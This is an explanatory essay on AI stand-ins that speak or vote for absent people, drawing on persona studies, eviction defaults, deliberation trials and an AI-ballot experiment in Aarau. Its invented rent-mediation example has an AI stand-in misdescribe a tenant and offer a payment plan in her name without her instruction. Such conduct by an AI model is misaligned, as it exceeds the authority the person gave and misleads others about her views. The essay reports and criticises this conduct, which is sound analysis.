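# Whether a caricatured AI stand-in is worse for a person than having none

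## The choice between a distorted stand-in and none

A stand-in is a person or system that speaks, votes or decides for someone who is absent. Lawyers, guardians and delegates have long done this, and developers now build AI systems that do it in meetings and public deliberations. If an AI system knows little about a person beyond the groups she belongs to, it can produce a caricature, which replaces her own views with exaggerated or uniform traits of those groups. Whether a caricature leaves her better or worse off than having no stand-in depends largely on what would have happened to her without one.

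In an invented rent dispute, a landlord claims $2,400 in arrears from a tenant, a 34-year-old hotel cleaner whose file lists her as Filipina. She misses the mediation session because her shift runs late, so an AI system speaks for her, using only the age, job and ethnicity in her file. It presents her as short of money and anxious to avoid trouble, and it offers $200 a month. In fact she has the money but withheld it because the heating failed in January, which the file does not mention and the stand-in never raises.

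### What the stand-in knows

The system in this example is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue the text a user supplies (the prompt). A persona prompt describes a person and instructs the model to answer as that person would. The model fills any gaps in the description with what its training text associates with people who fit that description.

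The description can be as thin as four lines, as in one set-up in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026): sex, age, education and income. In another, a model first turns such data into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, a race, hobbies and a most memorable experience. The biography reads like an account of a particular person, although it contains no further facts about anyone. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) prints a prompt that builds each participant from survey demographics, adds any earlier answers, and includes the instruction, "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". That may help a simulation, but in a mediation it would remove the signs that let a listener tell a guess from a report. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), models often slide back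 to generic answers despite distinct personas, but stronger attempts to force distinct roles can produce stereotyped or toxic caricatures.

A stand-in can work from group traits alone, from the person's own records, or from a fresh interview. The tenant's records might include her payment history and her emails to the landlord. For an interview, the system would call her the evening before the session and ask why she stopped paying rent. Companies already hold some records on most people, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) considers "digital twins", which are models of individuals, built from market research firms' panel data. It describes every such twin as lossy by design because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

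*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised) compared these inputs on the same people. The 1,052 participants, all US adults, had a two-hour interview with an AI and filled in surveys, which they repeated two weeks later. A model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing those answers.

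| What the prediction drew on | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Group traits | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Group traits therefore added about one percentage point compared with a rule that ignores who the person is. On this evidence, the tenant's stand-in would give an average respondent's views under her name.

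Personal data does not always bring the gain that Park and colleagues measured. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created AI "twins" by giving a model people's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested the twins in 19 new studies. They scored accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers, as a share of the scale's range. Twins with all the data scored 0.748, twins with only demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of twin. The twins with all the data were better at tracking how people differ from one another, but both correlations were low (0.197 against 0.145).

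One likely reason for the disagreement is that the input data matched the questions more closely in one study than in the other. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because the two are similar kinds of data, whereas the twins in the other work were tested on material unlike their input. The two teams also used different models and scores, so comparing their results cannot settle whether this explanation is right. If it is, extensive data on the tenant's shopping would do little to help a stand-in represent her in a dispute about heating.

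Predicting how people bargain over money looks harder still. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games with real payments, in which they chose how much to give, keep or entrust to others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 when it was given group traits and 0.29 when it was given a two-hour life-story interview and a survey. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the interview and survey did not make the model more accurate than either simpler method.

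An AI stand-in may represent a person better when the person is asked about the topic than when it relies on general knowledge of them. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored memory were more alike (mean similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649), and longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and a distinctive opinion can still misrepresent the user.

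### What happens when nobody speaks

A person is unrepresented when nobody speaks for her in a decision that affects her. The default is what happens to her in that case, and defaults differ so much that "no representation" describes several different situations.

In the harshest cases, a decision about a person goes ahead without her. Eviction courts work this way in much of the United States. In *Evictions by Default Judgment in Washington State*, von Geldern, Martin and Fyall (2024) followed 1,870 cases that landlords filed in six counties in January and February 2024. Of these, 37.5% ended in a default judgment, a ruling against a tenant who did not respond or did not appear. The state offers low-income tenants a free lawyer, but tenants who never engage with the court don't get one. In 2023 and 2024, observers for the Child Poverty Action Lab's *Dallas Court Observation Project* found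 that tenants came to less than half of the observed hearings, while landlords or their representatives almost always came. A tenant who would almost certainly lose by being absent risks little by having a poor stand-in.

A decision can also be postponed. The Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, a US statute that protects people in military service from lawsuits they cannot attend, provides for a pause when there may be a defence that nobody can present without the defendant, or when counsel cannot reach the defendant. The text is on govinfo, the US government's publications site.

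A protective default shields the absent person without anyone having to argue for her. If the mediation can produce no agreement without the tenant's signature, her absence leaves her lease and her complaint about the heating unchanged. Courts can offer some of this protection. Clark County, one of the six in the Washington study, stopped granting default judgments before a scheduled hearing, and only two of its 374 cases ended that way. Its overall default rate was 20.9%, against 48.0% in Snohomish County. Von Geldern and colleagues treat the rule as only a possible cause of the gap, and tenants who missed the hearing could still lose. *The Default Project* (2022), from the Massachusetts law reform institute MLRI, goes further and recommends that no tenant should suffer a default on a first court date.

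Finally, the decision may go ahead but leave her free to object afterwards. In English small claims, a party who was neither present nor represented may ask the court within 14 days to set the judgment aside and hear the case again. She must show a good reason for her absence and a reasonable prospect of success. A law can also combine defaults, as the American statute does by pausing some cases and allowing others to be reopened.

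### Bad outcomes and false portraits

Suppose the mediator disregards the stand-in's offer, asks about the state of the flat and helps the tenant get a rent reduction she is happy with. The outcome is no worse for her, but the stand-in has still told her landlord, in her name, that she is poor and easily frightened. The wrong of being misdescribed and harm to the outcome can each occur without the other.

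Some technical definitions of good representation register only the outcome. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe representation as making an individual's preferences present in a decision through a proxy. They judge the proxy by whether the decision comes out equivalent. Their measure is

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] ).

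Here π\* is how the real participants would behave, π̃ is how they behave once stand-ins replace some or all of them, τ is the decision procedure, ω is the outcome and Q assigns it a value for each participant. L measures the gap between the two expected values, and the overall measure is the worst gap across the procedures and valuations under consideration. A perfect stand-in has a gap of zero, but it can differ from the person in any way that leaves the expected payoffs unchanged, including in what it says. By this measure, the false portrait of the tenant does not count against the stand-in as long as the settlement is as good. The measure also compares the stand-in with the tenant's own participation, so a large gap shows how much worse the stand-in is than her presence, but not whether her absence would have been worse still.

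Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, acknowledge the worry that a system may predict a person's preferences accurately but have no authority from that person to act on them.

### What speaking for her can gain and cost

The same two writers, who co-founded the Habermolt platform, give the practical case for a stand-in. They begin with a tenant committee that is considering a rent increase while a resident who will pay it is absent. They argue that people like her are left out because including everyone takes too many resources, and that an agent that learns a person's view could present it for them. Even a weak stand-in may add some information and remind the others that she exists. A mediator who hears any voice from the tenant's side may also think to ask what is missing.

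A name card on the table would partly serve as that reminder without attributing any words to the tenant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours AI agents that take part in public decision processes for their users, but it also describes a more limited arrangement in which the AI notifies people when lawmakers take up an issue that matters to them. A message to the tenant an hour before the session might have been more useful than anything a model could say during it.

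The first drawback to weigh against these gains is false authority, the weight that listeners give a stand-in's words because they take them for the person's own. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), which develops AI stand-ins for people who miss meetings, warns that the model's biases or other participants' prompting may lead such a system to express views the absentee does not endorse. It also raises the question of whether a report of the meeting should attribute the stand-in's words to the absentee, and it suggests tags on AI-generated content and logs that the absentee can review. The logs help only if someone reads them, and Low and Duys found it hard to bring users back to check on their agents. They fear that, without such checks, a system would only appear participatory.

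Anchoring occurs when a first number or statement pulls later judgments toward it, even if it is uninformative. Once the stand-in has given a figure of $200 a month, the mediator and the landlord may haggle over whether it should be $180 or $250 and stop considering whether she owes less than the landlord claims. Anchoring can affect even a mediator who knows that a machine guessed the figure.

The strongest reason to prefer no stand-in to a distorted one is foreclosure, the loss of the chance to object later because others treat the person as already heard. The Court of Appeal's *Owen v Black Horse Limited* (2023) shows how a legal rule can cause it. Mr Owen had sued a lender over payments linked to an insurance policy. He sent his solicitor to the small-claims hearing but did not go himself, so the district judge struck out the claim. The Court of Appeal held that he had attended through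 his solicitor. Legal Futures' *Court wrong to strike out small claim where party was absent* reports that Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing's reasons included a comparison close to the tenant's case. On the lender's reading, an absentee without a lawyer would be better off than an absentee with one, because only the former could apply to set the judgment aside. The court did not consider that outcome rational, according to the summary in Estates Gazette.

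Under the ruling, a represented claimant does not lose the case by being personally absent. The ruling does not change the rule that only a party who was neither present nor represented can apply to have the decision set aside, and anyone else must appeal. If a tribunal counted an AI stand-in as the tenant's representative under a similar rule, a few wrong sentences in her name would deprive her of a second hearing, and unlike Mr Owen, she might not have chosen or instructed her representative.

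American law limits the harm a court-appointed stand-in can do to an absent servicemember. When a servicemember is sued and does not appear, the court appoints a lawyer. If the lawyer cannot locate the servicemember, nothing the lawyer does can waive the servicemember's defences or otherwise bind them, according to the text on govinfo.

An agreement made in the tenant's name deserves particular suspicion, because agreements in eviction cases can lead to the loss of a home. In *Pathways to Eviction*, Summers and Steil found four routes from an eviction filing to a forced move. In one, the tenant agrees to leave as part of a settlement, and in another, the tenant breaches a signed "civil probation" agreement. A plan to pay $200 a month could become a civil probation agreement if it lets the landlord evict her after one missed payment.

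A stand-in can reduce these harms by doing less. It can abstain from a question and leave the default in place. It can mark an answer as a guess and state its basis and likely error. Or it can put the question to the person before anyone decides. Agents on the Habermolt platform already abstain in one respect, since they join a deliberation only when they judge their memory of the user sufficient. This safeguard fails when an agent overestimates how much it knows about the user.

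### A two-stage comparison

A small model makes the trade explicit. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no study. Someone makes a first decision about the tenant, and if it goes against her she may later win a correction. Without a stand-in, the first decision suits her with probability a, and a bad one later gives way to a correction with probability c0. With a stand-in, the corresponding figures are b and c1. Her chance of ending with a decision that suits her is then

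- a + (1 − a)c0 without a stand-in;
- b + (1 − b)c1 with one.

Let a be 0.5 and b be 0.65, so that the stand-in, though distorted, improves the first decision. Let c0 be 0.6 and c1 be 0.2, because a mediator or court will often reopen a matter for someone who had no say but seldom does so for someone it believes it has heard. She then does worse with the stand-in, at 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72, than with none, at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80.

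The stand-in helps only if it lowers the chance of an uncorrected mistake, which means (1 − b)(1 − c1) must be smaller than (1 − a)(1 − c0). In the example, it doubles the chance that a mistake goes uncorrected, from 0.4 to 0.8, so to break even it must halve the chance of a mistake, which requires b = 0.75. Foreclosure lowers c1, and so does false authority, since a mediator who thinks the tenant consented sees nothing to correct. Anchoring can lower both b and c1, because a later review may start from the same bad figure.

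The answer depends heavily on the default and on whether errors can be corrected. If no correction is possible either way, c0 and c1 are both zero, and the stand-in is better whenever b exceeds a. A tenant whose default judgment nobody will reopen is roughly in this position. Under a protective default, with a at 0.9 and the other figures as before, absence gives 0.96, and the stand-in would need b = 0.95 to match it. If the law prevents the stand-in from binding her, as the servicemembers' statute does with the appointed lawyer, c1 can stay at 0.6. The original stand-in then gives 0.86, which is better than absence under the original default.

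The model has no term for the wrong of misdescribing someone, so a humiliating portrait and a faithful one score the same if both lead to the same decision. It also leaves out effects on other people. A repayment plan agreed in the tenant's name might become the template for her neighbours' plans, and the district judge in *Owen* struck out the claim partly because the lender had lost its chance to cross-examine the claimant. The model does not account for delay either. A correction counts as much as a decision that was right at the start, even if the tenant wins only after she has moved out, and a pause that protects her counts as harmless to a landlord who is waiting for rent.

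## AI personas that speak for identity groups

The tenant's stand-in portrayed her as poor and timid because her file held little besides her age, job and ethnicity. Such labels are easy to collect, and researchers and companies already use them to create personas that answer surveys or try out products in place of real people.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such personas with the people they imitate. The study had 3,200 human participants in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. The team instructed GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, to speak from the perspective of each identity. All four models were from 2023. For each identity, the team collected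 100 answers per question from people and 100 from each model.

The questions differed in how much the answer depended on identity. One asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Two asked for political opinions on the topics on which the groups disagreed most in a national survey. Three were labelling and rewriting tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive. The last three asked for ideas or reactions, such as the harms a new app might cause.

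### An outsider's view

Online text rarely records who wrote it. A blind man who posts about immigration may never mention his sight, so his post doesn't link his opinion to blind people. The phrase "blind person" appears mainly in text about blind people, which Wang and colleagues argue is at least as likely to be written by a sighted person. A prompt that names the group therefore steers the model towards outsiders' descriptions. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border and relied on sounds and words instead.

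Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, and checked whether a model's answers were closer to what members wrote or to what outsiders imagined. Their main measure represents each answer as a point, with texts of similar meaning near each other, and finds the member's answer and the outsider's answer nearest to the model's. Five other measures compare shared wording, average distances and positions on a five-point scale. Before comparing the answers, the team deleted words such as "woman" so that the label itself could not determine the result.

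With six measures and four models, each question gives 24 comparisons. The table counts those in which a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Persona | Life in American society (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, personas of women (26 of 48) and of Generation Z (27 of 48) also leaned towards the outsiders' version. The labelling tasks showed no such effect because the persona hardly changed the answers.

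These counts show how often the pattern appears, but not how large the differences are. The paper's charts give t-statistics, which grow with both the size of the difference and the number of answers. The six measures are also not independent tests, because they use the same answers. The result for White personas suggests that the cause is not simply prejudice against minorities. Wang and colleagues propose that White people seldom mention their own race, so most text that mentions it comes from others.

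### Narrow variety and fixed identities

Even an accurate picture of a group's typical member would misrepresent most of the others. Wang and colleagues found that all four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly all of the four measures of variety used. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five positions on the scale. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, as though everyone in the group used the same ones, but one human participant used both "he" and "they".

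The paper traces this to the way models learn. Training penalises a model by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards the likelier answer and discourages a wide range. That is too quick as a piece of mathematics. If 60% of a group answer A and 40% answer B, a model that gives A the probability q has an average penalty of

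−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. A model that learned perfectly would therefore give the minority answer its proper share. Some of the narrowing probably comes from later training, in which developers teach a model to give answers that people approve of, and Wang and colleagues themselves suspect this for the two GPT models. It cannot explain everything, since Wizard Vicuna's developers removed moralising answers from its training data and it was still less varied than people.

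A third problem is that a user who names an identity in the prompt presents it as the reason the speaker's answer differs. This encourages listeners to see group differences as innate and fixed, which philosophers call essentialising. GPT-4 opened replies to a friend's post with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when prompted to answer as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when prompted to answer as a White man.

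People who use identity prompts only to get a wider range of ideas can use other prompts instead. Wang and colleagues prompted models with personality types, political leanings, star signs and random personas, such as someone who owns a cat named George, and counted the distinct ideas in the answers. Every model could reach its widest range without prompts about race, gender, age or disability. Random personas did best on three of the four models, although part of their lead on one measure came from irrelevant details in the answers.

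The team also tried two remedies for the first two problems. The first replaces the label with a name common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man, because names accompany online text more often than labels do. This often moved answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, though not all the way, and it did less for White men and women. It cannot help people whose names don't reveal their identity, including those with impaired vision and non-binary people, whom the models misportrayed on both kinds of question. The second remedy raises the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At 1.4, GPT-4 matched human variety on one measure out of four, but only because its output had started to turn into nonsense.

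Wang and colleagues accept that identity-prompted personas may be worth their harms if they supplement people instead of replacing them (as in a pilot study), if a study would otherwise cost too much, or if taking part would expose people to distressing material. They consider it most wrong to replace people on questions that only members of the group can answer, such as what it is like to be a woman. They are less troubled by using personas to label messages, and least troubled by using them to collect a wider range of ideas. The tenant's stand-in replaces her at the mediation, so cost is the only one of these justifications that could apply.

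### Whether newer models do better

Wang and colleagues expected newer models to share these faults as long as developers trained them the same way. Later work mostly supports this, although it tests other tasks and does not repeat their experiment. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with texts by people. The models overemphasized race, overused culturally coded language, and told thin stories in elaborate sentences. A positive tone often hid the stereotyping. The paper calls this "algorithmic othering", in which minority identities become more visible but less authentic.

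The risk of distortion also differs between groups. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a paper by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups. The models rated Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the human raters did, and White heterosexual men more positively. The team measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the least shifting needed to turn one set of ratings into another. It was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32 taken from the human ratings alone. No model met the paper's standard of equal fidelity across race, disability, nationality, language or economic status. The models rated groups rather than speaking for them, so the results show the assumptions a persona may start from but not what it would say.

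In a study by Peng and colleagues, giving digital twins people's answers to 500 questions barely improved their accuracy, and the twins remained closer on average to a demographic stereotype than to the people they represented. Across 164 outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, a twin with the full record differed by an average of 0.132 from a persona given only the same person's demographics, and by 0.252 from the person. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

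The study's average correlation of about 0.20 between twins and people can rise without the twins becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. The second pair gets the order right, but each twin is still off by one point. The order is useful to a researcher who wants to know which person feels less in control, but the error matters more to someone whose twin speaks for her.

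Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They also had consistent biases, such as accepting hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts did. A worker who objects to such hiring could find her twin defending it. The team also tried the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature at zero. The team calculates that even for estimating a group's average answer, the whole panel of twins did only about as well as a sample of ten people.

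*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, from the same 2026 conference, shows that AI personas can give fairly accurate individual answers while losing the variety of the people they represent. It maps the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers alongside those of AI personas. Personas based on a real user's history ranked products fairly well, with accuracy between 0.72 and 0.85, and on one measure they were about 30 times closer to the real distribution than freely invented personas. But only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real users' range had a persona nearby. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity among personas in a group was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. Shopping is very different from politics or race, but the finding matters for any check on stand-ins, because a tester who looks at answers one at a time could approve every persona without noticing that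 people with unusual tastes are missing.

### Discussions with an added voice

None of this work compares a persona with having no stand-in. Several small trials come closer by adding personas to discussions that would otherwise have gone ahead without the people concerned.

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested AI personas at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. Staff and local businesses were absent, and the students who signed up already cared about the environment. After the students had talked in small groups for half an hour, an AI tool used the transcript to invent three people whom the plans might affect and list what each might object to. Several of these personas were small-business owners worried about costs, and some groups then added questions about small businesses to their list for an expert panel. The students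 agreed most strongly that the tool had started discussion of missing perspectives.

The idea came from an earlier assembly, where students played the absent people and struggled to do it convincingly. This affects how much weight to give the finding about outsiders' imitations, because if the alternative to the AI is a student pretending to be a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper gets an outsider's imitation either way. However, the trial had no control group, and no real shopkeeper checked the personas. Students came away with some new questions, while local businesses got at most a chance that somebody would discuss their costs. One delegate feared that the tool would become a poor substitute for inviting people.

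For a Dutch experiment reported in *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues grouped the answers of more than 12,000 people to a national climate consultation and built a persona from each cluster. Sixteen master's students, in groups of four, discussed North Sea wind farms and compulsory energy improvements for homes. Every three minutes, the system picked a persona whose view was missing from the discussion, explained why it was missing and raised an argument with supporting evidence. In the comparison sessions, an AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

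Groups of like-minded people often become more extreme as they talk. When AI personas represented viewpoints missing from the group, fewer participants moved further in the direction their group had leaned at the start, and most groups ended up more moderate. With an AI that sought agreement, two of the four groups became more extreme. Participants rated the personas higher than the agreement-seeking AI for widening the range of arguments (5.17 against 3.98) and, by a smaller margin, for easing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86). They reported learning more about other views but not feeling more respect or empathy for the people who held them.

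Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, and four groups are too few to support much more. Because an AI took part in every session, the experiment also cannot show whether the personas were better than having no AI. All the measured gains went to the students. The people who had answered the consultation may have had their arguments heard, but nobody asked them whether the personas had presented those arguments well.

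In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) had three Chinese students at Japanese universities discuss how to prevent conflicts in a fictional international dormitory. The team then built an AI agent to represent them, using their introductions, their action plan and a transcript of the discussion. Seventeen Japanese students worked on the same problem. Nine could chat with the agent, while eight read a document with the same material. The team told the agent to say that it was inferring the Chinese students' view whenever it went beyond what they had discussed.

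Both groups improved on seven of eight measures, including attitudes towards Chinese students. On a seven-point scale, anxiety about contact fell by 1.17 points with the agent and 0.34 with the document, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agent group also started out more anxious (5.30 against 4.40), which left more room to improve. In interviews, several people who read the document said they could picture the Chinese students as real people. Several who used the agent said it sounded like a representative of the group instead, and three had stopped trying to imagine the Chinese students' position because they left that to the agent.

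Two of the three Chinese students reviewed the agent's 30 replies. One accepted 29 and the other 28 as something they had said or would agree with. The errors included mixing up details of their lives. The agent was far more faithful than a persona based only on a label, and it drew on less than an hour of discussion among the people it portrayed. Still, the researchers measured changes only in the Japanese students. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of less powerful groups gained more from telling the other side their own perspective than from considering the other side's. An agent that tells it for them may take over the part of the conversation that would have helped them most.

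In Rotterdam, the listeners had some power to act on what they heard. *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025), a master's thesis, describes four sessions in which about 28 civil servants discussed new uses for the city's neighbourhood hubs. Blom interviewed 12 young adults for about half an hour each and turned the transcripts into personas that spoke aloud in the meetings. When one group focused on social activities, a persona named Daan objected that he mainly needed a quiet, professional place to work. In response, the civil servants began to discuss more flexible spaces.

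In Rotterdam, the usual alternative to a persona is a thin summary of residents' views. In an earlier project on the city's housing plans, officials reduced children's detailed ideas to three general recommendations. A persona that keeps the detail could improve on that, but Blom did not compare the two. He also carried out the interviews, built the personas and analysed the results himself, and the interviewees came from his own social circle. The neighbourhood's manager warned that an earlier version, built from a documentary, mostly reproduced the "usual suspects" whom officials already hear.

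Some civil servants wanted the personas to agree on a compromise before presenting it, which would have removed the variety that Blom had worked to keep. Others feared that colleagues would stop visiting neighbourhoods. Those who often met residents tended to be more critical. The civil servants got new ideas and could speak bluntly without hurting anyone, but the thesis measured no benefit to young people in Rotterdam. They would benefit only if the city changed the hubs in a way that suited them.

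### Who may speak for others

The Chinese students agreed to take part in a study, but nobody asked a shopkeeper before a persona complained in a shopkeeper's voice. Scholars' position authorises them to write theories that express other people's needs and goals. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asked whether that authority is legitimate, and whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. The same questions apply to whoever writes a persona prompt.

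The history of disability gives reasons to be suspicious of AI personas that speak for identity groups, because substitutes have made it easier to leave out the people with first-hand knowledge. Wang and colleagues recount that relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and argued for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wish for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to simulate blindness, although blindfolded people do not deal with the world as blind people do.

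One response is to speak only for oneself. Alcoff argues against simply retreating into silence, and the tenants who lose by default are a reason to agree with her. People who stay silent avoid making mistakes, but the absent person suffers for it, and less scrupulous people are left to speak instead. Speaking for absent people can also harm them, though, when it hides an absence that would have prompted someone to invite them.

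Some spokespeople volunteer, while others "simply get drafted into the role", according to *Who Speaks For You?* (2024), a Philosophy Talk radio discussion with Wendy Salkin, who wrote a book on informal political representation. The philosopher Emmalon Davis has written about people whom others treat as spokespersons for their group. Suppose the only Chinese student in a seminar has to explain what Chinese students think. Her classmates assume she knows about people she has never met, and they may then mistake her own opinion for the group's. If they have already heard "the Chinese students' view" from an AI persona, they may treat her as an exception when she disagrees with it.

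Philosophy Talk also asks what responsibilities a spokesperson takes on. Someone who speaks for others uninvited could reasonably be expected to find out what they think, admit what is guesswork, accept corrections and step aside when they can speak for themselves. A neighbour who speaks up at a council meeting can do all this, and the others can reproach her if she doesn't. Reproaching a persona is no use, so these duties fall on the people who build it and use it in discussions. Hata and colleagues met some of them by marking inferences and asking for a review. The campus tool met almost none, since its shopkeepers had no real counterparts who could have corrected it.

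### A false description with a good result

The campus personas could win local shops a grant that the owners welcome by portraying shopkeepers as indifferent to the climate. If that portrayal wronged the owners, the grant would not obviously make up for it.

Someone who judges only by results can explain the unease as a concern about later harm, since the students will remember the portrait and may treat the next shopkeeper accordingly. Wang and colleagues list several harms of this kind, such as stronger stereotypes and a belief that groups differ by nature. To find out whether anything is wrong apart from these effects, suppose that the students forget the portrait and never meet a shopkeeper again.

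An AI stand-in can be compared to a forged letter. Suppose someone writes to the council in a woman's name and obtains a permit she wanted. Even if every word is true, she can object that the writer used her name without asking. If the letter also falsely calls her destitute and frightened, she has a second objection, which getting the permit does not remove, because it was for her to decide how to present herself. If she had told the writer to say whatever would work, the letter would be just as false and the council might have a complaint, but she would have little ground for one. Clients similarly let their lawyers dwell on hardship. The writer therefore wrongs her by replacing her account of herself without her agreement, even if the outcome is good.

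Flattering portrayals can also wrong people. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found "benevolent bias" in cheerful portraits of minorities. On the argument from the letter, a flattering falsehood still displaces what the person would have said.

The argument applies to the tenant, whose stand-in used her name, but it is weaker for a persona that names nobody. A real shopkeeper can object only that such a persona was presented as speaking for people like her. Each member of the group has a smaller complaint than the tenant's, but no member can consent for the rest. The argument may also apply too broadly, since opinion polls, novels and council summaries all simplify groups, and few people think that each of them wrongs everyone it describes.

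A statement such as "Shopkeepers may worry about the cost" raises a point that anyone can check, but a character who speaks in the first person, with an income, a political leaning and a life story, presents an invention as testimony. One delegate in the trial by Fulay and Roy proposed dropping the characters and listing the missing points instead. Other delegates liked the biographies because they made the concerns feel real, which a list might not do. But in the Dutch experiment the personas seemed to have their effect mainly through their arguments, which a plain list could also supply.

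## AI ballots for residents who do not vote

A persona that only votes does not portray the person to listeners, and researchers can check whether its ballot changes the result. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used a real local vote to compare the result when everyone voted with the result when some people were missing, and then added AI ballots for the missing people. Few other studies compare a stand-in with absence so directly. The journal version (2026) covers 363 elections and more than 50,000 AI personas.

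### A town budget with 33 projects

In 2023 the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs of public money through participatory budgeting. Residents proposed more than 161 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot, including a 500-franc remembrance project and a 25,000-franc water playground. Each voter had ten points to spread over at least three projects. Of 14,310 eligible residents, 1,703 voted, or about 12%, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025).

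Most towns that run such votes fund the most popular project first, then the next, until the money runs out. Aarau used a different rule, called equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares, and they cannot spend the same money on another project. With 1,703 voters, each share is about 29 francs, so the remembrance project needs about 18 supporters and the water playground more than 850. A further step then spends most of what is left. Under equal shares, 17 projects won, compared with the seven that the usual rule would have funded.

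Before the vote, the organisers invited residents to fill in a survey, and 505 of the people who later voted did so. Majumdar and colleagues gave a language model each person's answers, including their age, education, district and political views, which of nine kinds of project they supported, and which groups they thought the projects should benefit. They then listed the projects with their costs and asked the model which ones a person with this profile would prefer. These personas were therefore based on much more than an identity label. Leaving out the project preferences reduced the match with real ballots by 18.1%, more than leaving out anything else.

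The team tried six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The main results on non-voters come from the even older GPT-3.5, and current models might do better.

### How closely the ballots matched

The team compared each AI ballot with the person's own by checking which project each ballot preferred in every pair, ignoring ties. The score is the share of the person's preferences that also appear in the AI ballot. For example, a voter who approves projects A and B out of five prefers each of them to C, D and E, which makes six preferences. An AI ballot that approves A and C shares only two of these (A over D and A over E), so it scores 33%, although one of its two picks was right.

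In the actual vote, the average match between AI ballots and real ones was only 5.68%. The match was about 28% for a practice survey question that offered five invented projects, and 84.5% for the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, in which personas built from a national survey chose between two candidates.

Guessing is easier with fewer options, which explains part of the difference. A coin toss between two candidates is right half the time. If the measure works as described, three projects picked at random from 33 would overlap with a voter's preferences by about 8.5% on average. The comparison is rough because the study's figure combines several kinds of ballot, but it gives no reason to think the models could predict what individual residents of Aarau wanted.

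### What the AI ballots restored

Aarau's real non-voters left no ballots to compare with. Majumdar and colleagues therefore simulated abstention with 252 people who had voted and had answered surveys both before and after the vote. They picked out three kinds of people who seemed likely to stay away from such votes: 126 with low engagement, 115 with low digital literacy and 106 with low trust. For each kind, they took these people's ballots out of the count, replaced some or all of them with AI ballots, and did the same with random groups of equal size. They then calculated

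recovery = (C_AI − C_absent) / (1 − C_absent).

C is the similarity between the winning projects and those that win when all 252 people vote. If absence lowers C from 1 to 0.8 and AI ballots raise it to 0.9, the recovery is 50% of the loss.

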